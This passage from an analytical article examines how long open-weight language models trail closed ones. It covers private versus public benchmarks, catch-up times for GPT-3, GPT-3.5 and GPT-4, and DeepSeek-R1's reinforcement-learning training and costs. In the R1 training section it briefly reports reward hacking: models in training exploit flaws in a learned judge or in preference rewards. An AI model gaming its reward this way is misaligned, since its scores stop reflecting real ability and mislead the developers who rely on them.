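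CAISI's results don't show how much each of these causes contributes. PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 questions are private, and DeepSeek scored low on both, as one would expect if contamination had raised its other scores. But DeepSeek also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which uses challenges from an existing platform that Arizona State University developed and which CAISI doesn't count among its held-out tests. Leaked questions therefore can't easily be the whole explanation. A weakness at hacking and unfamiliar problems would fit all three results.

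In the WeirdML maintainers' data, open models lag furthest in the category the maintainers call reasoning. All three benchmarks in that category are private, so these data also can't distinguish an effect of privacy from a weakness in reasoning. A cleaner test would give the same models public and private questions written to the same specification.

Lambert thinks it would be naive to attribute the Chinese laboratories' results to overfitting, although he believes they focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading American laboratories do. He writes that open models are very far behind on WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2 but do unexpectedly well on many other tests. If those include obscure tests that developers had little reason to prepare for, memorised answers are unlikely to explain the good scores. When he uses open models, he mostly notices that they are less robust. For example, they handle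 long contexts less well, and he has to restart an agent's context more often.

### Reasons the private lag may be too long

An open model's score depends on who hosts it. People with a private benchmark don't want to send their questions to the model's developer, so they often use another host that promises not to keep any data. The WeirdML maintainers do this, as do Epoch AI, for its FrontierMath benchmark, and METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete. Third-party hosts sometimes introduce bugs that make a model slightly worse, and these bugs are hard to detect. Closed models are less affected because their developers host them.

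CAISI avoided third-party hosts by running DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and it still found an eight-month lag. To check for configuration errors, it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond. Because GPQA-Diamond consists of separate questions, this check might miss a fault that appears only in long sessions with many commands, such as those in PortBench. Cloutier and colleagues also hosted the open models themselves, using the software versions and hardware that were current when each model came out.

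Some private benchmarks are less private for closed laboratories than for anyone else. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems. The ARC Prize Foundation doesn't publish the questions in its semi-private sets, but it has to send them to a closed model through the developer's own API, which carries some risk of a leak. If this has helped the closed models, they crossed thresholds earlier than they should have, and the lag looks longer than it is. FrontierMath and its hardest tier, ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2 make up half of the eight private benchmarks. WeirdML, METR's time horizons and a test of everyday reasoning called SimpleBench have neither problem, and in each case one organisation ran every model in the same way. (CAISI's suite also includes ARC-AGI-2, so its result and the WeirdML maintainers' are not fully independent.)

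The lag on public benchmarks could look too short because developers choose favourable settings when they report their own scores. Epoch AI ran three of the nine public benchmarks itself, but most scores on the other six come from developers or outside submissions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of expert-level questions, every open model that counted as the first to cross a threshold did so with a self-reported score. Part of the difference between public and private benchmarks may therefore come from whether developers or someone else measured the scores.

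The private estimate also rests on only about 110 crossings over 17 benchmarks, or six or seven per benchmark, spread over several years. A lucky score by the first model to cross can shift any one of them. Missing tests matter even more. A reader of the study pointed out that METR's latest result for a Chinese model dated from November 2025. The same reader asked what would happen if the ARC Prize Foundation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on ARC-AGI-2 and it scored 40%, a little below the 46% that CAISI measured. The maintainers agreed that this would add lags of about five months behind some closed models and eight to nine months behind others, and said that scores like this could affect their results. The estimate of eight to ten months is therefore not settled, and a handful of new results could lower it.

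### Tests that are too easy and tests that are too hard

A benchmark is saturated when all the best models get nearly everything right. GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, saturated quickly. RedMonk (2026) counts 16 months from GPT-3.5's result in December 2022 until models had effectively solved it, and by late 2024 an open DeepSeek model had matched Claude Sonnet's score of about 96%. If lags are measured at thresholds five points apart, the only threshold left is 100%, which a few faulty questions can make impossible to reach. GSM8K can therefore be used to measure almost no new lags, however far apart the models of 2026 are.

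MMLU is in a similar position, since GPT-4o already scored 88% on it in 2024. In CAISI's evaluation of the open model Kimi K2 Thinking, seven models all scored between 85.5% and 90.2% on MMLU-Pro, a successor designed to be harder. The same seven ranged from 16.7% to 73.5% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. These models will therefore look closer together on a composite that weights MMLU-Pro heavily than on one that weights Cybench heavily.

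Today's hard tests probably can't distinguish between older models. The most demanding knowledge-work test in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* uses tasks from business projects that run for several weeks, with thousands of source files, and allows up to 500 turns per task. The first GPT-4 and the open models of 2023 would presumably all score close to zero. Multiple-choice tests have a higher floor. Random guessing on MMLU scores about 25%, and weak models cluster just above that.

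Testers therefore have to keep replacing their benchmarks, and each replacement can change the gap. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* describes one such change, from saturated knowledge tests to harder business tasks. The nine tests in version 5.0.1 of the index do not include GSM8K, MMLU-Pro or GPQA Diamond. One of the nine, AA-Omniscience, gives separate credit for correct answers and for not making answers up, so a model that guesses whenever it is unsure loses points it would keep on an ordinary quiz.

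Chinese models fell slightly further behind on newly added tests such as this one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. The best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. This 18-point gap is twice the nine points between GLM-5.2 and Claude Fable 5 in June, but the real gap didn't necessarily double. The closed laboratories had released better models in the meantime, and the index had changed, so the two gaps are not directly comparable.

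## Catching up with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

OpenAI published GPT-3 on 28 May 2020, and nearly three years passed before outsiders had the weights of a model that clearly beat it. Followers took about a year to match GPT-3.5 and 14 to 16 months to match GPT-4. These intervals are rougher than those for 2025 and 2026 because nobody put all the early models through the same tests as they came out, so many of the comparisons come from developers testing their own models.

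### GPT-3: equal size before equal performance

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. OpenAI described its design and training data in a paper, but let people use it only through an API. The first open attempts to reproduce it focused mainly on matching its size.

In February 2022 the volunteer research group EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B. It had 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3, and was weaker overall. In May Meta released OPT-175B, which was the same size as GPT-3. In July BigScience, an international research collaboration, released BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters.

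Open developers had therefore matched GPT-3's size after 23 months, but it is less clear that they had matched its performance. By Meta's own assessment, OPT-175B was roughly comparable to GPT-3 on standard language tasks. Meta gave the model's weights only to researchers who applied for them, so it was not quite an open-weight model in the sense used here. Anyone could download BLOOM, but BigScience had trained it on 46 human languages. This left less English text to learn from, and most of the usual tests are in English.

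The clear match for GPT-3 came from much smaller models. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, trained on far more text relative to their size than GPT-3. Meta reported that even the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks. Meta again intended the weights only for approved researchers, but they "leaked almost immediately", according to *LLaMa*, a page of Matuschak's personal notes, and anyone could then find them.

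Open models took 23 months to catch up with GPT-3 if we accept Meta's claim for OPT-175B, and 33 months if we require a clear match. The second figure seems safer for comparing capability. Parameter counts would have been misleading, because BLOOM had slightly more parameters than GPT-3 without clearly matching it, and the LLaMA model that beat GPT-3 had less than a tenth as many.

### GPT-3.5 and its disputed starting date

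GPT-3.5 is harder to date because OpenAI used the name for a series of models. OpenAI released the first of them to developers through its API in March 2022, as updates to GPT-3. It released ChatGPT, which it had fine-tuned from a model in the series, on 30 November 2022, and GPT-3.5 Turbo in March 2023. Epoch AI's October 2025 table gives 28 November 2022 as the publication date of code-davinci-002, one of the March 2022 models, and lists versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo from as late as January 2024.

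Two open models are candidates for the match. Meta released Llama 2 70B on 18 July 2023, and Cloutier and colleagues call it the first open model that approached the frontier. In Meta's own results it came close to GPT-3.5 on MMLU and on grade-school maths, but was far behind in programming. The French company Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B on 11 December 2023, and reported that it matched or beat GPT-3.5 on most standard benchmarks. Depending on where the count starts, the lag comes out as follows:

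| Counting from | To Llama 2 70B | To Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| First GPT-3.5 models, March 2022 | 16 months | 21 months |
| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | 8 months | 12 months |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 | 5 months | 9 months |

The earliest date, March 2022, is probably too early, because the models available then were probably not as good as the ones Meta and Mistral later compared themselves with. The GPT-3.5 scores that Meta used came from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which appeared a year after the first models in the series. The Turbo date is too late, because people had already been using a comparable model in ChatGPT for three months. Twelve months, from ChatGPT to Mixtral, is therefore a reasonable central estimate, but anything from eight to 21 months is defensible.

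Later testing hardly settles how far open models trailed GPT-3.5. Epoch AI ran many of these models on GPQA Diamond, an expert-level science test with four options per question, so random guessing scores about 25%. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 30%, Mixtral 29% and Llama 2 70B 25%. Mistral's smaller 7B model scored 14%, below chance, probably because it often failed to answer in the required format. The comparison also uses the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is six weeks newer than Mixtral. On this evidence alone, one could argue that Mixtral had no lag.

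### GPT-4: 14 months or 16

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The better-known model to match it is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released 16 months later. On the day Llama 3.1 came out, Matuschak compared Meta's figures for it with those for the original GPT-4. Llama 3.1 405B scored 88.6% on MMLU, two points higher than GPT-4. On HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, it scored 89.0%, 22 points higher.

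HumanEval results also illustrate why a single benchmark can't show that one model has caught up with another. The smallest Llama 3.1 model, with 8 billion parameters, beat the original GPT-4 by more than five points on HumanEval's programming exercises. But it scored 25% on Epoch AI's run of GPQA Diamond, no better than guessing.

The earlier candidate is DeepSeek-V2, which came out on 7 May 2024 and tied with GPT-4 under Epoch AI's rule, with 125 ECI points to GPT-4's 126. A one-point gap is hard to interpret at this end of the scale. A late version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 119.6, so one point is about a sixth of the gap between that model and GPT-4. But OpenAI's June 2023 update of GPT-4 scores only 122.1, so either the update made the model considerably worse or the scores of these older models are uncertain by several points.

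Epoch AI's GPQA Diamond results give some independent evidence. The figures after the ± sign are standard errors. As a rule of thumb, a difference between two scores is unlikely to be due to chance if it is at least about twice their combined standard error.

| Model | Released | GPQA Diamond (%) | ECI, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 version (closed) | 13 June 2023 | 33 ± 3.3 | 122.1 |
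| GPT-4 Turbo (closed) | 6 November 2023 | 43 ± 2.0 | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B (open) | 11 December 2023 | 29 ± 2.5 | not compared here |
| Claude 3 Opus (closed) | 4 March 2024 | 48 ± 3.0 | 126.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2 (open) | 7 May 2024 | 42 ± 2.0 | 125 |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 13 May 2024 | 49 ± 2.6 | 128.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (closed) | 20 June 2024 | 56 ± 2.5 | 130.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (open) | 23 July 2024 | 51 ± 3.1 | 128.1 |

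DeepSeek-V2 beats the June version of GPT-4 by nine points, a little over twice the combined error, which supports the conclusion that it matched GPT-4. However, Epoch AI ran DeepSeek-V2 through DeepSeek's own service under the general name deepseek-chat, without a version date, so the score may come from a later update.

The same results also show that a tie rule can mislead when there is little data. Mixtral trails GPT-4 by only four points, about one combined error, so on this test alone it would count as having matched GPT-4 after nine months. Mistral claimed only that Mixtral matched GPT-3.5. The ECI is less vulnerable to this problem because it draws on many tests.

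Epoch AI hasn't always counted DeepSeek-V2 as a match for GPT-4. Its *2024 Impact Report* describes Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 as the first downloadable models comparable to GPT-4. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* likewise credits Llama 3.1 405B with matching GPT-4 on WeirdML, the private machine-learning benchmark, more than a year later. The 16-month lag for Llama 3.1 405B is therefore better supported than the 14-month lag for DeepSeek-V2, though 14 months is plausible.

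Putting the three generations together gives these intervals:

| Closed model | Open model | Test | Months | How firm the match is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 28 May 2020 | OPT-175B, May 2022 | Meta's choice of language tasks | 23 | Weak: equal size, roughly equal scores by Meta's account, restricted weights |
| GPT-3, 28 May 2020 | LLaMA, February 2023 | Most of the benchmarks Meta used | 33 | Good, though the weights spread through a leak |
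| GPT-3.5, 30 November 2022 | Llama 2 70B, 18 July 2023 | MMLU and grade-school maths | 8 | Partial: far behind in programming |
| GPT-3.5, 30 November 2022 | Mixtral 8x7B, 11 December 2023 | Standard benchmarks, by Mistral's account | 12 | Fair, but the starting date is disputed |
| GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | DeepSeek-V2, 7 May 2024 | ECI | 14 | Statistical tie, one point behind |
| GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B, 23 July 2024 | MMLU, HumanEval and ECI | 16 | Good: ahead on all three |

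Open developers took about half as long to match GPT-4 as to match GPT-3. Catch-up had therefore sped up well before o1, although three generations of one company's models are weak evidence of a trend.

### Epoch AI's study of November 2024

*How Far Behind Are Open Models?*, a November 2024 Epoch AI study led by Ben Cottier, analysed hundreds of notable models released since 2018, according to TIME. It compared the best open and closed models on benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. It also examined how much computation was used to train each model, which had historically been a good guide to capability.

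Cottier concluded that the best open model performed as well as closed models had about a year earlier. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on policy for open models, gives the study's range for this lag as roughly 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

The GPQA Diamond scores above help explain the wide range of lags behind the average of "about a year". Claude 3 Opus reached 48% in March 2024, and 4.6 months later Llama 3.1 405B became the first open model in Epoch AI's results to beat that score. On MMLU, the same Llama model closed a 16-month gap, counted from March 2023 because GPT-4 had already scored about 86% then. On GPQA Diamond, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 reached only 33%, and the closed scores that Llama 3.1 405B had to match came much later.

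The lag behind GPT-4 is similar when measured by training computation. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4. Nvidia's open model Nemotron-4 340B came close 15 months after GPT-4, with 1.8 × 10^25, and Llama 3.1 405B passed it a month later, with 3.8 × 10^25. The two measures of the lag agree partly by coincidence, because DeepSeek-V2 had tied with GPT-4 using about a twentieth of the computation.

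*Beyond the Binary* recounts that Epoch AI expected the gap to close rapidly. TIME suggested that an open Llama 4 could shrink it further. The gap did shrink within months, but because of DeepSeek rather than Llama 4, which fell short of expectations. Llama 4 Maverick, from April 2025, scores 133.5 on the ECI, still about a point below o1-preview.

### What set the pace

Money was one constraint. EleutherAI depended on donated computing, and BigScience on a French public supercomputer. By 2024, training a competitive model cost far more. Meta used about 47 times as much computation for Llama 3.1 405B as for Llama 2 70B, released a year earlier.

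A final training run of 3.8 × 10^25 operations would cost roughly €50 million, which few organisations could spend on something they meant to give away. Epoch AI's notes list the speed of Nvidia's H100 chip as about 989 trillion operations per second, and Meta got around 40% of that in practice. At this rate, the run would take some 27 million chip-hours, priced here at €1.90 each, the figure in Epoch AI's notes on a Mistral model. The estimate excludes salaries, data and all earlier experiments.

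Meta could release its models openly because it earned its money elsewhere. TIME reported that Mark Zuckerberg wrote in a July 2024 letter that "selling access to AI models isn’t our business model" and that he expected future Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry. By then Meta had released OPT-175B, LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, which were most of the open models in the table. For much of this period, the open-closed lag therefore depended on how quickly Meta could train a comparable model and whether it was willing to publish it. If Meta had kept Llama 3.1 405B private, open developers would have had only DeepSeek-V2's disputed tie, and a firm match with GPT-4 might not have come until DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024.

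Secrecy may have been a third reason rivals took time to catch up. OpenAI had explained how it built GPT-3, but its report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, its training data and the amount of computation. Outsiders still don't know these precisely. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4's training computation runs from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25 operations, so the top is more than five times the bottom. For Llama 3.1 405B, Epoch could use the number in Meta's paper.

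Followers matched GPT-4 in about half the time they had needed for GPT-3, even though OpenAI had documented GPT-3 and kept GPT-4's methods secret. Secrecy may have slowed them, but other changes outweighed it. ChatGPT's success had drawn far more money and people into the field by 2023, and developers had learned from LLaMA that a smaller model trained on more text could beat a larger one. Followers also knew from GPT-4's scores what a bigger training run could achieve, even if they didn't know exactly how OpenAI had done it. By the end of 2024, Epoch AI could list Mistral Large, GLM-4, Doubao Pro, Nemotron-4 340B and Grok 2, each from a different company, as models on GPT-4's scale.

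### The summer of 2024

Llama 3.1 405B matched a 16-month-old model, and on Epoch AI's index it also tied with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time, which was a month old. The two are also hard to tell apart on GPQA Diamond, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet's five-point lead is only 1.3 times the combined error. Llama stayed tied with the best closed model for a little over seven weeks, from 23 July until OpenAI released o1-mini on 12 September.

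Air Street Press reached the same conclusion that autumn, writing that the gap between open and proprietary models "appears to be no more". Fortune (2024), covering Air Street's report, listed Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Grok 2 among the models that had eroded OpenAI's lead.

Closed models still led Llama on some tests. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that on WeirdML, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had both made significant advances over GPT-4, while Llama 3.1 405B had only reached GPT-4's level. This fits the pattern in later years, when open models have tended to look weaker on private tests than on public ones.

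The leading models had also been improving slowly. On the ECI, the highest score by a closed model rose from GPT-4's 126 in March 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130 in June 2024, or four points in 15 months. Over the next 14 months, up to GPT-5, it rose by 20. If a point means roughly the same at both ends of the scale, the best closed models hardly improved in the first period. An open model that matched GPT-4 16 months late could therefore be almost level with the best model of its day, which would have been impossible with the same lag a year later.

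The pause ended on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini. At its higher reasoning setting, o1-mini scores 136.8, nearly nine points more than Llama 3.1 405B, which scores 128.1. Some of this gap would probably have opened that autumn even without reasoning training. Google's 24 September update of Gemini 1.5 Pro scores 132.2 and Anthropic's October update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 133.6, though neither is a reasoning model. Alibaba's open Qwen2.5-72B, which Epoch AI's table dates to 19 September, scores 130.0.

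## From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1 came out 130 days (4.3 months) after o1-preview and matched OpenAI's reasoning models on most tests of mathematics and programming. People usually cite that gap as the lag, but it could be as short as one and a half months or as long as eight and a half, depending on which two models we compare. OpenAI's o1-preview was an unfinished model, and the company released a better version before R1 appeared.

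| Date | Model | Months after o1-preview | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview | 0 | closed |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | 2.3 | not released |
| 28 November 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview (Alibaba) | 2.5 | open |
| 5 December 2024 | o1 | 2.8 | closed |
| 20 December 2024 | o3, announced only | 3.3 | closed |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 | open |
| 20 January 2025 | Kimi k1.5 (Moonshot) | 4.3 | closed |
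| 28 May 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 8.5 | open |

### The first replications

DeepSeek (2024) announced R1-Lite-Preview ten weeks after o1-preview and claimed that it matched o1-preview on AIME and on MATH, another set of competition problems. Its AIME scores rose steadily with the length of its reasoning traces, a pattern OpenAI had also reported for o1. *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, a forum post from that day, judged the model weaker than o1-preview outside mathematics and coding. Its author had thought that Chinese companies were at least a year behind the frontier and wrote, "now I don't know what to think".

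People could use R1-Lite-Preview only through DeepSeek's chatbot. DeepSeek promised open models, but the one it released in January was R1, which has more parameters, as *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* points out.

Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, which came out about a week after R1-Lite-Preview, was the first of these models that anyone could download. By Alibaba's own figures, it scored 50% on AIME 2024, five points more than o1-preview, but 65% on GPQA Diamond, eight points less. Judged by these AIME scores alone, open models caught up with o1-preview in two and a half months.

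Moonshot presented Kimi k1.5 the same day DeepSeek released R1, and reported that it scored 77.5% on AIME 2024, about the same as o1. Moonshot had also used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers, though with a different algorithm. Neither company could have worked from the other's paper, so more than one laboratory was evidently able to develop the method. But Kimi k1.5 was closed, so it isn't evidence of how far open models trailed.

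### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek first made an experimental model called R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, the pretrained model behind DeepSeek-V3. The base model has 671 billion parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). Developers normally fine-tune a base model on worked examples before applying reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped this step because it suspected that human examples would limit the strategies the model could discover.

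The reasoning questions covered mathematics, programming, science and logic, and nearly all had answers that a program could check. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check this way. It also decided against using a second neural network to judge the reasoning, because models in training tend to exploit flaws in such a judge, which researchers call reward hacking.

At each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. DeepSeek initially limited each attempt to 32,768 tokens and doubled the limit after 8,200 steps, when both accuracy and answer length jumped.

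DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), scores each attempt against the others at the same question. This score, A, is called the attempt's advantage. If only one of the 16 attempts is right, the mean is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so the right attempt gets an advantage of +3.87 and each wrong one gets −0.26. If 15 are right, each right attempt gets only +0.26 and the wrong one gets −3.87. The algorithm therefore gives the most weight to rare successes on hard questions and rare failures on easy ones.

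Training then adjusts the model to increase this quantity, averaged over the group:

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − βD

- ρ (rho) is the probability that the model now gives to the attempt, divided by the probability it gave when it wrote the attempt.
- clip replaces ρ with the nearest limit if it falls outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε.
- D is a penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model, and β sets the size of the penalty.

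The ratio ρ is needed because the attempts are slightly out of date. DeepSeek's system generated 8,192 attempts at a time and used them in 16 batches, so the model had already changed 15 times by the last batch. If the one right attempt above is now 1.5 times as probable as when the model wrote it, its first term is 1.5 × 3.87, or about 5.8. For the first round of reinforcement learning on R1 itself, DeepSeek set ε to 10, so this term stops growing once the attempt is 11 times as probable as it was originally.

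The penalty was very weak. If r is the reference copy's probability for some text divided by the current model's, then D = r − ln r − 1. When the current model gives the text twice the reference's probability, r is 0.5 and D is about 0.19. With β set to 0.001, the penalty is about 0.0002, far less than the advantages in the example. DeepSeek also replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so R1-Zero could move a long way from its base.

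An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), uses a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer. This takes a lot of memory, and the prediction is difficult when the model may later revise what it has written. *DeepSeek-R1* compares the two algorithms on a smaller DeepSeek model. With a common default setting, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO, but it came close after tuning. GRPO therefore needed less memory and was easier to set up, but it was probably not indispensable. DeepSeek researchers had introduced it in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, so it was not a response to o1.

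### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was good at mathematics but awkward to use. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and it was weak at writing and open-ended questions. DeepSeek made R1 from the same base in four further stages:

1. **Cold start.** DeepSeek collected R1-Zero's correct and readable answers to thousands of questions. Human annotators rewrote some of the traces in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote more of them to match, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then fine-tuned V3-Base on these examples.
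2. **Reinforcement learning on reasoning.** This used GRPO again, with an added reward for the share of words in the right language. The reward slightly lowered performance, but it made the traces easier to read.
3. **Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples.** The model from the second stage wrote several answers to each reasoning question, and DeepSeek kept about 600,000 correct ones. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks, and fine-tuned V3-Base on the whole set.
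4. **Reinforcement learning on everything.** This stage combined checkable questions with general requests, which reward models scored for helpfulness and safety.

DeepSeek used the preference scores only in the last 400 of the fourth stage's 1,700 steps, because using them for longer led to reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains the order of the stages similarly, saying that reasoning skills are fragile at first, so preference-based rewards become practical only once the earlier stages have made those skills secure.

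*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the version of the paper published in *Nature*, gives the model's scores after each training stage. The last column shows AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's.

| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
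|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 75.8 | 1,444 | 24.7 |
| After stage 1 | 59.0 | 66.1 | 1,534 | 50.1 |
| After stage 2 | 74.0 | 70.7 | 1,687 | 55.8 |
| After stage 3 | 78.1 | 71.2 | 1,746 | 62.1 |
| R1 (after stage 4) | 79.8 | 71.5 | 2,029 | 87.6 |

With its simple training, R1-Zero already scored almost as high as R1 on AIME, so a follower who cared only about competition mathematics could have stopped there. R1-Zero also scored higher than R1 on GPQA Diamond. Training on the small cold-start set lowered the AIME score by 19 points. The later stages recovered that loss, but they mostly improved programming and produced answers that people would want to read.

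### R1's scores against o1

DeepSeek compared R1 with the version of o1 that OpenAI released to developers on 17 December 2024. It took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing the model from mainland China, so the two companies didn't test the models under identical conditions. The o1-preview scores below come from OpenAI, whose September announcement didn't include results for the last four tests.

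| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | o1-preview | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 39.2 | 44.6 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (%) | 59.1 | 73.3 | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces rating | 1,134 | 1,258 | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming problems (%) | 36.2 | – | 63.4 | 65.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair (%) | 42.0 | – | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Aider-Polyglot, editing code (%) | 49.6 | – | 61.7 | 53.3 |
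| SimpleQA, short factual questions (%) | 24.9 | – | 47.0 | 30.1 |

R1 matched o1 on AIME and competitive programming, and scored far above o1-preview on both. On GPQA Diamond it still trailed o1-preview by the equivalent of about four questions out of 198, a gap that could easily be chance.

R1's tie with o1 on SWE-bench Verified is weak evidence of catching up, because OpenAI's reasoning training had not yet produced a lead there. Anthropic's October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, scored 50.8%. R1 trailed o1 by eight points on code editing and by 17 on short factual questions. Factual knowledge comes mainly from pretraining, and R1 scored only five points higher than DeepSeek-V3 on these questions.

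Test questions in the training data could have inflated R1's AIME score, since the 2024 contest took place before V3-Base's knowledge cutoff in July 2024. DeepSeek removed training texts that shared a run of ten words or symbols with a test question, but acknowledged that this wouldn't catch paraphrases. The 2024 Chinese high-school olympiad is a better check because it took place after the cutoff. R1 scored 78.8% on it, almost the same as on AIME, while GPT-4o scored 10.8% and o1-mini 67.6%.

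Some evidence also came from outside DeepSeek. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous answers, R1 shared first place with o1 and an experimental Gemini model on 24 January 2025 when the rankings were adjusted for length and formatting. But users' preferences are only a loose measure of reasoning.

### What the $294,000 paid for

DeepSeek puts the cost of training R1 at $294,000, assuming each Nvidia H800 chip rents for $2 an hour. R1-Zero accounts for $202,000 of this, the later reinforcement learning for $82,000 and creating fine-tuning data for $10,000. The two reinforcement-learning runs used 512 chips for about 278 hours in total, or less than 12 days.

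This $294,000 figure leaves out the base model. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at about $5.6 million at the same rental price, 19 times as much as the reasoning training. The figure also leaves out salaries, failed experiments and the trial runs on a 30-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek used to test the method before scaling it up. It is roughly what the final runs would cost a laboratory that already had V3-Base, the training software and the right settings. OpenAI has not published a comparable figure for o1, so nobody can say how much less R1's reasoning training cost.

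### Three lengths for one interval

**R1 came out about 4.3 months after o1-preview.** That was the wait between the first reasoning model and an open one that was broadly as good at mathematics and programming. It is the most useful figure for someone who wants to know how soon a new kind of capability becomes available to download. However, R1 scored 35 points higher than o1-preview on AIME, and QwQ-32B-Preview had already passed o1-preview on that test almost two months before R1.

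**The lag from o1 to R1 was about one and a half months.** This is how long OpenAI's finished product was on the market before an open model equalled it on the tests where it had gained most. The figure might matter to a customer or investor, but it is a poor measure of how long DeepSeek needed to respond, because OpenAI had published scores for o1 on 12 September, including 74.4% on AIME. Competitors therefore knew roughly what to aim for almost three months before they could use the model. R1's lag behind o1 is also 4.3 months if counted from the publication of those scores.

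**The lag was about 8.5 months, from o1-preview to R1-0528, when measured across a broader set of tests.** Cloutier and colleagues combined several tests from the period into one score and found that the original R1 was still 12.1 points behind o1-preview. Only the updated R1 of 28 May 2025 closed the gap. This is a stricter standard because an open model had to match OpenAI's first reasoning model on more than a few tests. The result fits the weaknesses in R1's scores, although it depends on which tests go into the average.

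The starting date for the 8.5 months may also be wrong. Cloutier and colleagues count from o1-preview's release but refer to the closed model as o1. OpenAI has withdrawn o1-preview from its API, so tests run in 2026 would have to use the finished o1, unless an older o1-preview result was available. If their score is for the finished o1, R1-0528 matched it 5.7 months after o1's full release.

### Was reasoning easy to copy?

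Reasoning was harder to copy than R1's short lag, brief training runs and simple rewards suggest, because the training needed a strong base model and DeepSeek had only just finished one. On the tests Cloutier and colleagues used for the earlier era, DeepSeek-V3 scored 94.1 and GPT-4o 95.5. In mid-2023 the comparable scores had been 39.9 for Llama 2 and 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. If OpenAI had released o1 then, open developers would have had to catch up in pretraining before they could make much use of reasoning training.

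The base model matters in GRPO because the model learns nothing about correctness from a question if all 16 attempts fail. V3-Base started at 15.6% on AIME. A model that solves a question 15.6% of the time has a 93% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. A weaker model that solves it 1% of the time has only a 15% chance, so most of the computation would be wasted. These figures are only illustrative, since real success rates vary from question to question. Guo and colleagues likewise conclude that pretrained models already have "substantial potential" for reasoning, which hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computation can bring out.

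After September 2024, followers also knew that large-scale reinforcement learning produced large gains, and that more training and longer answers both helped. OpenAI had to decide whether the method was worth the money before anyone had shown that it was. It withheld the reasoning traces and the details of the method, but followers could still rule out many alternatives. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which would make R1 a less independent achievement. R1's paper then made catching up easier for everyone else. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, an outside researcher said the model had been "quite influential" among AI researchers.

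The 4.3 months between the releases don't measure how long either company worked on the problem. Cloutier and colleagues cite OpenAI's paper on rewarding individual steps of reasoning and its hiring of the researcher Noam Brown, both in 2023, as early signs of its interest. OpenAI's work therefore probably began more than a year before it released o1. But DeepSeek had a head start too. It had already published GRPO, and according to Cloutier and colleagues, every major laboratory was publishing research on using more computation when answering by mid-2024. R1 may therefore have been partly a copy of o1 and partly the result of work already under way, and the release dates alone can't show how much each contributed.

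DeepSeek's reproduction was also limited mostly to problems whose answers could be checked quickly. DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each attempt took a long time to evaluate. R1 also could not use tools such as search engines or calculators. DeepSeek expected to fix both limitations in later versions.

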